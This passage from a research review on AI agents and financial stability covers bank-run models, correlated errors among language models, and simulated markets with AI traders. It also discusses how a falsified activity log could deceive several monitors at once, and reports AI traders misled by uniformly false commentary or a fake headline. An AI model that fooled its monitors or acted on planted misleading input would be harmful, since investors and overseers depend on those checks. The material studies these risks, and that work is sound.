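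Danielsson and Uthemann then add a difference in speed, using a method from Sakovics and Steiner, in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, for groups whose members affect each other unequally. AI agents make up a share μ of investors and always get out when they run. People get out only with probability *p*, and a failed attempt pays the same as staying. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

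The term in square brackets is the average success rate of an attempt to run. With *c/b* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when they are half of all investors, and 0.4 when they are all of them. A system that could survive losing 25 per cent of its investors is safe with no AI agents but fails in the other two cases.

When all the investors in a market are people, at most half get out even if everyone tries, because people are slow. This slowness protects the system and gives each person less reason to run. Agents remove that protection for everyone, and people become more likely to run because they expect agents to get out first.

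But people would have the same effect if they could leave faster. If a banking app with instant transfers raised *p* from 0.5 to 1 in a market with no AI, θ* would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, just as it does when agents replace everyone. Conversely, if agents succeeded only half the time because banks delayed their transfers, θ* would remain at 0.2 however many agents there were. In this formula, AI affects θ* only by helping investors leave faster.

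The model also holds *b* and *c* fixed. If agents made it cheaper to stay, so that *c/b* fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a market made up entirely of agents would have the same threshold as the original market of people. On the other hand, every investor in the model pays attention, but most real depositors rarely look for a better bank. Agents would look more often as well as withdraw faster, so the model may understate their effect on deposits.

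#### Better private information

More precise private signals leave θ* unchanged, because the investor at the cut-off still has no idea how their signal ranks among the others, but they change how many investors run when the system's true strength is above or below that threshold. Suppose θ* is 0.4, everyone who runs gets out, and signal errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the true strength is 0.45, about 15 per cent of investors run needlessly and the system survives. If it is 0.35, about 65 per cent run and the system fails. When signals are wrong by at most 0.01, nobody runs in the first case and everybody runs in the second.

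Precise information therefore prevents pointless withdrawals, but it makes runs all-or-nothing. It also makes agents less likely to discipline a badly run bank by withdrawing gradually. If signals were noisy, the bank's managers would see 15 per cent of depositors leave while there was still time to act, whereas with precise signals they might see no withdrawals until everyone tried to leave.

#### Shared information

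When investors rely mainly on a signal they all share, the model may no longer have a single outcome. If everyone sees the same accurate reading, θ = 0.3, then everyone staying and everyone running are both equilibria, as at the bank with 100 depositors. A rumour or a sudden price move could tip investors from one to the other.

Private signals rule this out by making investors unsure what others have seen. An investor with a very bad signal runs whatever others do. One with a slightly better signal expects a few such investors to run, and so runs too, and so on up the scale. Similar reasoning works down from investors whose signals are so good that they stay whatever others do. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, below which investors run and above which they stay. A strong shared signal undermines this reasoning, because investors then know roughly what everyone else knows.

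Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to give shared information more weight, since firms buy data from the same few vendors and copy the designs that work best. But they also expect AI to sharpen private signals, which would have the opposite effect. Several equilibria appear only if the shared signal is precise enough relative to the private ones, and the model does not establish which kind of signal AI would improve more. In the model, agents are also rational investors who maximise their payoffs. Simulations can test whether language-model agents behave this way.

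#### Wrong-way risk and policy proposals

Outside their formal model, Danielsson and Uthemann describe what they call wrong-way risk. Agents earn trust by doing simple tasks well, so firms gradually give them more important decisions. But crises are rare and differ in their details, so past data are the poorest guide to the decisions that matter most. Most human managers have little experience of crises either, so they might not do better than agents. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce day-to-day price swings but make extreme events worse. Their model contains one decision and no ordinary days, so the forecast of smaller day-to-day swings rests on their wider argument.

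They propose that central banks and regulators:

- build expertise and AI systems of their own, probably with private companies, because doing it alone would require large public investment;
- connect these systems directly to those of banks, to ask how the banks would respond to an intervention, add up the answers and repeat the exercise with the result;
- keep a register of the AI systems that financial firms use for critical work;
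- set up emergency lending that starts automatically, without waiting for officials to decide.

Automatic central bank lending is the most direct response to the problem in the model. If agents know that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a set amount, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. This could remove the equilibrium in which everyone runs. But investors who count on a rescue have less reason to be careful. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may learn to get round circuit breakers by anticipating them, and a published trigger for lending could lead to the same behaviour.

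The direct links between AI systems would work like an exercise that the Bank of England has already run with financial firms, but faster and with more rounds. However, an agent may act differently in a crisis from how it said it would in a rehearsal. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that nobody can learn from past data how institutions and politicians will react to the next crisis.

Sakovics and Steiner ask whom to subsidise so that a group coordinates at the lowest cost. They find that the best targets are those who affect others most and are least affected by them. In a run, fast agents endanger others most, so this result suggests that a regulator with limited means might begin by slowing them down or rewarding them for staying.

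### What monitoring can remove

Automated monitors can share errors, as traders can. Nagaraj and Lee apply the variance formula to them and find the same floor. If five monitors all read one activity log, an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five, and a sixth monitor that reads it adds almost no protection. Monitors that draw on different sources lower ρ and therefore the floor.

Nagaraj and Lee also make a stronger claim, that no amount of monitoring can remove the risk of a shared failure that nobody can undo. Suppose such failures arrive at random at a rate Λ of 2 per cent a year. The chance of at least one in T years is

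1 − e^(−ΛT)

which is about 18 per cent over ten years. In their model this figure is the same for any number of monitors, however fast they are and whatever powers they have. The only way to reduce the risk is to change the system beforehand, either by taking away the agents' ability to do the irreversible thing or by limiting how many of them depend on the same model. A trading firm does the former when it makes its system reject any order above a fixed size, since a monitor that spots a huge trade afterwards cannot reverse it.

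The conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first is that the harmful act takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it. The second is that its rate depends only on what the agents can do, not on how anyone monitors them or responds. Nagaraj and Lee defend these assumptions but also explain where they stop applying. If an hour passes between a payment order and the moment it becomes final, a monitor that reacts within minutes can cancel it. They count the delay as prevention because someone must build it into the system in advance. But the delay helps only if someone or something is watching, so in practice prevention and monitoring work together. Monitoring could also lower the rate of harmful acts over time if near misses led owners to remove dangerous permissions.

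Where harm builds up gradually, Nagaraj and Lee agree that monitoring can be decisive if it is fast enough. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards its limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 readings to distinguish the drift from ordinary variation. It detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds if it takes a reading every tenth of a second, but needs more than 17 minutes if it takes one every 30 seconds.

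A bank run falls between these cases. A single instant transfer may be final, but a run consists of thousands of them, and a bank that notices the first few per cent may still be able to slow the rest. The impossibility result therefore applies less to runs than to an irrevocable action that many agents take at the same moment. A run becomes more like such an action if precise signals lead everyone to withdraw at once.

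The risk of deliberate attacks strengthens the case for limiting dependence on one model. The more agents use a model, the more an attacker gains by compromising it, while the cost of the attack may hardly change. A widely used model is also likely to be well defended, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that this will send many criminals towards easier targets. Strong defences may not deter a hostile state that cares little about cost. Past cybercrime, mostly committed for money, is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

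The size of the shared risk is unknown. All the numbers in Nagaraj and Lee's models are illustrative, and failures across a whole population of agents are so rare that a supervisor may have seen one or none. Even after such a failure, a supervisor could not tell from total losses whether the agents shared a flawed model, infected one another or copied each other's behaviour. Each cause needs a different remedy, and telling them apart would require deliberate changes to the system, such as varying which agents can contact each other.

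## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

The correlation between agents' errors, ρ, sets a minimum for the error of the whole crowd. Researchers can estimate ρ by giving many models the same problems and comparing their mistakes. They can also let models trade in a simulated market, where the experimenter chooses the fundamental value and can measure how far the price strays from it.

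### How alike models decide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because any two good models will agree on most of the right answers. In one set of about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a second set, the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

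Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also converge on them. Kim and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, but they cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

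Another way to express similarity is to ask how many independent forecasters a group is worth. For N equally good forecasters, the answer is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which is N if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. The market of ten picked the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

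The figure of 1.4 applies to copies of one model. Among four different small models, the correlation was about 0.40, which would make a group of ten equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Begin and colleagues also warn that their quiz may have raised the correlation because it is built around popular misconceptions.

The paper attributes much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent and the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. Ten copies would make about a third fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes would fall on the same questions. By the earlier formula, the variance of the share of copies that err on a given question would therefore rise from 0.11 to 0.13. Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic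 or subject expert, reduced the correlation somewhat. In the small Llama model, it fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Models also make correlated errors when they forecast real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors, which would make three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper's own estimate is 1.3). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models from different developers judged the outcomes of prediction market questions. Combining their answers raised accuracy by one percentage point, whereas independent errors would have allowed a gain of about nine. Mixing models is still worthwhile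 if they are chosen well. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which used 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, the best teams combined accurate models whose errors were only weakly related.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the size of price swings and analysts' views. For each model, the study fitted a line that predicts its trade from the gap alone, then compared the remainders, the parts of the trades that the lines didn't predict. Suppose a share worth $120 costs $100, and the line predicts that a model will buy four shares. If it buys seven, perhaps because the price has been rising, the remainder is three. If other models also buy more than their own lines predict, their remainders are correlated,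 and averaging over more models won't remove them.

The floor was about half the variance of a single model, so the combined remainder of models of this kind would vary about as much as that of two independent ones, however many a market contained. More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by an exam or by users' ratings. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference to the correlation, which suggests that buying from several suppliers may not do much to diversify a market.

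The evidence for the link with capability is thin. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one odd model can affect more than a quarter of the data. The usual significance tests treat the pairs as if they were independent. Any remaining similarity between two models is also not necessarily a mistake, because analysts' views can be informative and two good traders may sensibly respond to them in the same way. Weaker models may share just as many habits but behave so erratically that the habits are hard to detect.

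More capable models might be more alike but make smaller errors. Ross and colleagues found that ρ rises with capability, but did not establish that the floor, ρσ², also rises.

### Employers that share a hiring model

Kim and colleagues tested how similarity between models affects a job market. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms were hiring for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of being rejected by all 20 firms would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview and 75 per cent would get none. Some applicants were unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were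 mistakes.

Firms that find their favourite candidates taken will usually look further down the list. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy, and matched them using a procedure like Gale and Shapley's. Thirty people got jobs whichever models the firms used. When the firms shared one model, the people hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the strongest candidates received many offers and could choose among them.

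Sharing a model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. When firms ranked people at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application. When all the firms used the same model, the applicant who sent 30 was only about twice as likely, because the same model tends to judge an applicant the same way each time. Shared hiring tools could therefore discourage people from using agents to send large numbers of applications.

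Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, which was less likely to find them the best candidates. They did best with the latest models from several companies. Those models agreed with each other more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### A market that reads the same commentary

In a share market, unlike in the hiring simulation, each trade changes the conditions for the next one. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's fundamental value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of a language model, and each saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value. The others bought and sold at random. The price rose when there was more buying than selling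 and fell when there was less.

As AI traders replaced random ones, the price stayed closer to fundamental value. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average gap between the two was $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with its larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that responded more strongly to a wrong price. For every dollar of underpricing, Gemini bought about 1.5 shares and Sonnet about 1.15. The responses were therefore apparently not yet strong enough to make corrections overshoot. Ross and colleagues mention that AI traders made the worst moments more unstable, but they give no figures.

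Random traders are an easy standard to beat because they ignore fundamental value. Any trader who reads the estimate of that value and buys when the price is below it will bring the price closer to it. The result shows that these models can move prices toward fundamental value, but not whether they do it better than the people they might replace.

In the next experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments mixed good and bad news, the AI traders still kept the price closer to fundamental value than random traders did. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. The pricing error then grew as the share of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders.

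The models often traded in the wrong direction. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards fundamental value, compared with 54 per cent for Haiku and 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With mixed commentary, the figure was 100 per cent for all three.

Much of this error follows from the instructions. If every trader followed the comments exactly, the price would settle roughly a quarter below fundamental value. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the models would obey. People might have obeyed too if all eight analysts agreed and there was no other source to check. The market also lacked the well-informed traders who, in Friedman's argument, bring a price back to fundamental value by buying underpriced shares for profit.

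The experiment was small, with three runs for each combination of model, commentary and share of AI traders (the earlier one had five). Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture would have resisted better. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that three models from different companies all sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline. In their simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent without any false news, and hard loss limits enforced outside the model removed the effect.

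### Copying other traders

Ross's traders went wrong because they read the same thing. Many warnings about AI in finance concern a different problem, herding, in which traders copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for herding by repeating a 2009 experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London.

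In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, white for good news or blue for bad. They can also see the price and all earlier trades. Before seeing their signal, traders say what they would do if it were white and what they would do if it were blue. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the signal, while one who would buy on both after most others have bought is herding.

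Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so it always pays to follow one's own signal. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In the second version, copying others can be profitable because the price reacts slowly, as whoever sets it thinks there has probably been no news. The models still followed their own signal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the professionals.

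The models behaved very differently from one another, which the averages do not show. In the first version, Llama followed its signal in 98 per cent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71 per cent. Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed theirs in only 37 and 38 per cent, less often than the people did. These two often traded on one colour and did nothing on the other.

The professionals did not herd much either. Hansen and Lee estimate that herding accounted for about 5 per cent of the professionals' decisions in the first version and 6 per cent in the second. More often, the professionals refused to trade regardless of the signal. The models did not herd at all, but herding was a fairly small part of what the professionals did wrong.

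The models' explanations suggest why they didn't copy anyone. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. In one case from the second version, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a white signal made the asset worth 70 on average and a blue one 30, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But the earlier traders had signals too, and three more purchases than sales put the odds at about 11.5 to 1 that the asset was worth 100. A blue signal would lower those odds only to about 5 to 1, which gives an expected value of 83, still above the price, so the best choice was to buy on either colour.

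The same habit led the models to trade against the crowd in 9 per cent of decisions in the first version. After a series of sales pushed the price down to 15.52, one model was willing to buy even on a blue signal, because it still put the value at 30.

#### When the prompt says that copying pays

A trading firm would presumably not leave this money on the table. Hansen and Lee therefore changed the prompt so that it told the models, at each turn, when herding would maximise their expected profit. In the second version of the game, behaviour changed sharply:

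| | Finance professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Traded on one signal only | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Did something else | 23% | 0% | 12% |

The guided models earned about 15 units of the game's currency on average, compared with 3.8 for the unguided ones. Herding also appeared to strengthen the incentive to herd. It was the most profitable choice in 37 per cent of decisions with unguided models and 82 per cent with guided ones, because each copied trade lengthened the run of trades that later agents saw.

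A general instruction to seek profit had no such effect. Hansen and Lee told models that they were professional traders trained to maximise profit, or rational agents who use all available information. They also varied the value of the game's currency from nothing to a million pounds a unit. None of this changed the results much. The models herded when someone had done the calculation for them, but that calculation would be difficult in a real market, where nobody knows for certain when copying is profitable.

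In a later draft of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulate how these habits would affect prices over 100 rounds. Prices approached the true value faster with the unguided models than with people, and a market split evenly between people and models did nearly as well. Guided models were faster still in the typical run, but in a few runs early wrong signals started a chain of copying that never ended. After 100 rounds, three-quarters of the runs had a pricing error of no more than 0.13, while the worst had an error of 99.99, almost the largest possible. Such a market would do extremely well on the measure of ordinary swings but poorly on that of rare collapses.

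The simulation assumes that agents never change their habits, even after many rounds of losses. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at learning from other traders' trades. If so, they would herd more often without being told to.

### Bubbles when everyone knows the value

Prices can also rise far above fundamental value when traders have no private information to copy. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) adapted a classic experiment that has repeatedly produced bubbles among people. After three practice rounds, 20 copies of one model traded shares of a single stock for 20 rounds. Each began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 per cent interest per round, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7. A share was worth 14, because 14 units of cash also earned 0.7 in interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back all the shares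 at 14 each. The prompt explained all this and stated that a share was always worth 14.

Averaged over all markets, the price still rose above 14 and then fell back, but results varied widely among the 14 models. With six of them, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the typical gap stayed below 0.6. It was about 5 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than 10 with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. (These gaps are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Ouyang and Sui report.) Llama 3.1 produced the largest bubbles of all, while Llama 3.3, the next version of the same model, produced almost none. Claude 3.7, however, did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5.

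Ouyang and Sui asked each agent to forecast prices before trading, which let them trace how a bubble grew. When the price had risen, agents expected it to keep rising, and more so over ten rounds than over the next one. They usually placed orders that matched their forecasts, which people often fail to do. An excess of buy orders in one round predicted a higher price in the next, which confirmed the forecasts and completed a positive feedback loop.

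The agents often acknowledged in their notes that the share was overpriced. A second model scored the notes for 20 kinds of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. The notes may not show how an agent reached its decision, but they did predict which orders it placed.

Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies each of two different models. Adding DeepSeek V3 to a market of GPT-4o mini made the bubble much smaller. In other pairings, mispricing was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Steady traders have a limited effect in this market because the rules forbid short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall), so once they have sold their own shares, they cannot push the price down any further.

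#### Whether instructions changed behaviour

Ouyang and Sui wrote two instructions for each of the 20 kinds of reasoning, one encouraging it and one discouraging it, and gave each instruction to every agent in a market. The reported figures appear to be average prices. With no added instruction, the figure was 17.0. Encouraging agents to chase rising prices raised it to 22.3, and discouraging this lowered it to 15.4. Telling agents to believe in a "new era" that justifies high prices raised it to 22.5, and warning against such beliefs lowered it to 14.9.

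Many other instructions made no clear difference. Instructions that encouraged herding gave 17.1 and those that discouraged it gave 16.5, both within the range expected by chance. About a third of the 40 instructions had a statistically significant effect, far more than the two or so expected by chance.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. This would be inexpensive and would take effect before a bubble forms, unlike a circuit breaker. But a firm may profit from a bubble if it sells in time, so it would have a reason to weaken the instructions. Requiring the same text would also make agents more alike. If the text anchored them to an estimate of value that turned out to be wrong, they would all trade towards the wrong price.

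The experiment had no human traders. Ouyang and Sui cite work by Henning and colleagues (2025), in which models traded more rationally than people in a similar market. Hansen and Lee cite another experiment, by Muntoni, in which AI traders' prices were steadier than people's but depended on the wording of the prompt. The safest reading is that some models are much less prone to bubbles than people and others are not, and that a model's general reputation is a poor predictor of how prone it is to bubbles.

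### Why models can copy less and still err together

Traders must watch each other to herd, but their errors can be correlated even if they don't. A group of traders can therefore herd less and still suffer more from correlated errors.

Suppose 100 traders each have an independent private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. If they all follow their signals, the chance that most of them trade in the wrong direction is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose each trader instead asks the same model to interpret the news, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time. Every trader is better informed, and nobody copies anyone. But when the model is wrong, all 100 traders are wrong, so the chance that most of them trade in the wrong direction rises to one in ten.

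Each set of experiments leaves out one way that traders could come to act alike. Hansen and Lee had a computer draw each trader's signal separately, so their game could detect copying, but the traders' information varied by design. Kim and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues in their 64 scenarios, had the models answer alone, so copying was impossible and any similarity had to come from the models or the material they were given. Hansen and Lee point out in their later draft that if firms use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, traders' signals will become more alike, and agents that faithfully follow their own signals will then act alike too.

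One of Hansen and Lee's tests produced a shared error without any herding. They changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, the reverse of the convention in Western markets. Although the prompt explained this clearly, Claude 3.5 sold on every good signal and bought on every bad one. The newer Claude 3.7 did not make this error, so a market that used both models would have been partly protected.

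The right remedy depends on whether agents are copying each other or misreading information in the same way. Hiding recent trades from agents, or delaying their publication, could reduce copying but would not correct a shared misreading. Using a variety of models helps only to the extent that the models differ, and the measured correlations suggest that they differ less than their brand names imply. Neither measure helps much when the news itself is wrong, as it was in Ross's market. Agents would then need an independent source to check against, or a limit on how much they can sell before someone reviews the situation.

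## Experiments on bank runs and fund withdrawals

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

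On the simplified figures in Rajan and Ruaño's *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Silicon Valley Bank, like the bank with 100 depositors in the earlier example, could repay everyone eventually but not all at once. It owed depositors $173.1 billion and had $13 billion in liquid assets and $174 billion in long-term ones. If it held the long-term assets to maturity, they would return $1.131 per dollar, giving it about $210 billion in total. If it sold them quickly at a 15 per cent discount, it would have only $161 billion, or 93 cents per dollar of deposits.

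Suppose the bank has promised $1.114 per dollar to depositors who wait. Once its liquid assets are gone, it must sell $1.18 of long-term assets to pay out $1, and those assets would have grown to $1.33. The bank no longer owes the $1.114, so each dollar withdrawn leaves it about 22 cents worse off. On these figures, the bank could no longer pay the remaining depositors in full once about $98 billion had left. The first day's withdrawals were below that amount, but the second day's would have exceeded it.

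Silicon Valley Bank was weak before the run, however. It had failed its own liquidity tests, removed its protection against rising interest rates and relied on uninsured deposits. Weakness alone does not explain its failure. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that 10 per cent of US banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, and few of those failed. The course notes *Bank Runs and Failures* summarise historical evidence that banks that failed in a run looked almost identical to banks that failed without one. Runs have mostly hit banks that were already weak. Experiments can test whether AI agents would also run on sound banks.

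### Learning to avoid a sound fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina* (2026), replaced the investors in a mutual fund with AI agents. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are active and choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of others who redeem. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 units of assets to raise 1 unit of cash, and those who stay bear the loss.

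| Strength of the fund (θ) | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | Staying pays, if all 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

Regardless of what the others do, investors should redeem below 0.5 and stay invested above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues first trained 30 Q-learning agents over 500,000 rounds. The agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to redeem with a probability of one half would do the same.

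The researchers then added default risk, so that the fund paid out at the full rate with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to investors who stayed. The average payoff did not change, so an investor who cares only about the average should have behaved as before. The Q-learners, however, now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, including a range where redeeming is the worse choice whatever other investors do.

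The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone is staying:

1. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth, so an agent's estimate of its value hovers around 1.6. Redeeming always pays 1.
2. The agent gives its latest result a weight of 0.1, so each default cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. Any given five rounds have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of going this way, but training is long enough for it to happen.
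3. Redeeming now looks better. The agent redeems, receives 1 and learns nothing more about staying.
4. Only a random experiment could correct the estimate, and the agent experiments less and less as training goes on.
5. Each agent that redeems lowers the payoff of those who stay. If all 29 others have redeemed, staying is worth 1.05 on average, and a single default can push the last agent's estimate below 1.

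The opposite mistake, overestimating the return from staying, corrects itself because the agent keeps staying and observes the actual return. When a default occurs, all the agents that stayed lower their estimates together. The result looks like a panic, but it could begin as a correlated error, without any agent reacting to the others, and then get worse as the agents interact.

The threshold at which agents began to stay depended heavily on the size of the rare loss. It fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.77, when a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average was held constant. It rose to about 0.95 when the fund could run out of money, as a bank can. Slower learning only delayed the drift towards redeeming.

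A lone Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best action only if it keeps trying every action and gives new experiences less and less weight. These agents did neither. Anand and colleagues defend the design by arguing that firms will limit experiments because they cost money. A firm could instead train its agents in a simulation, where experiments are cheap, or have them average all their past results. The finding is best read as a warning about one common way of training agents.

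### Language models that disagree about each other

The same researchers gave the decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy decided once, from a description of the rules. All the copies redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. Default risk made almost no difference because the copies worked out the average payoff. They could also calculate how many others had to redeem before staying was no longer worthwhile. At θ = 0.6, for example, they correctly put the number at 20.

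In the middle range, some copies redeemed and others stayed, despite having the same prompt. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the copies' reasoning. Copies stayed if they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. They redeemed if they expected the others to be cautious, treated them as equally likely to redeem or stay, or planned for the worst case. Even with the randomness setting at zero, tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to switch a copy from one line of reasoning to another.

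This makes withdrawals hard to predict, but a partial run usually does less damage than a full one. Kazinnik, interviewed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), calls language models safer for stability and Q-learners more predictable. The comparison used only one language model, and its behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. Fewer copies redeemed when the prompt gave the same payoffs but did not mention a fund.

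When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the copies no longer disagreed about what others would do. Each reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below a cut-off, as in the threshold model of runs. When the true θ was 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because their readings differed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest such private signals as a possible remedy. The signals make withdrawals easier to predict but do not eliminate needless ones. The cut-off is about 0.57, so investors still withdraw from funds with a θ between 0.5 and 0.57, although they would all earn more if everyone stayed.

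### Twelve chances to leave a bank

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren tested newer models in a game where depositors repeatedly decide whether to withdraw. The bank has almost exactly the proportions of Rajan and Ruaño's simplified Silicon Valley Bank, scaled down to 15 units of deposits. In each of up to twelve rounds, the fifteen depositors see the bank's finances and the previous round's withdrawals. Each then states a probability of withdrawing, and a computer uses it to draw the decision at random. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives.

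The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units, and those who remain recover about 0.84 per unit. If the only possible outcomes were survival and this partial recovery, staying would be worthwhile only for a depositor who thought the bank had at least a 59 per cent chance of surviving.

Fu and colleagues ran five episodes with each of seven models, using the same model for every depositor in an episode. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 episodes (77 per cent). It failed in every episode with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and in none with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

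A second game has eight lenders and one borrower. The loans fall due two at a time, and each lender can demand repayment or extend the loan. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 episodes (83 per cent), including all five with DeepSeek, which had always saved the bank. In a third game, a crowdfunding project needs 14 of 15 backers, and only 23 per cent of episodes ended without a launch. Hesitation is less harmful there, because backers can still pledge later and get a refund if the project never launches.

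Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank or borrower would survive if everyone cooperated but could easily fail otherwise. The borrower in the lending game is especially vulnerable, as the published figures imply that it becomes insolvent once the first two lenders both demand repayment. Of the 29 defaults, 26 came before any of the borrower's assets had matured.

Asking for probabilities may also have added to the failures in the bank game. A seemingly calm depositor that reports a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in each round has a 72 per cent chance of leaving over twelve rounds, and if all fifteen depositors did the same, the bank would usually fail. Some of them might have stayed every time if asked for a plain yes or no.

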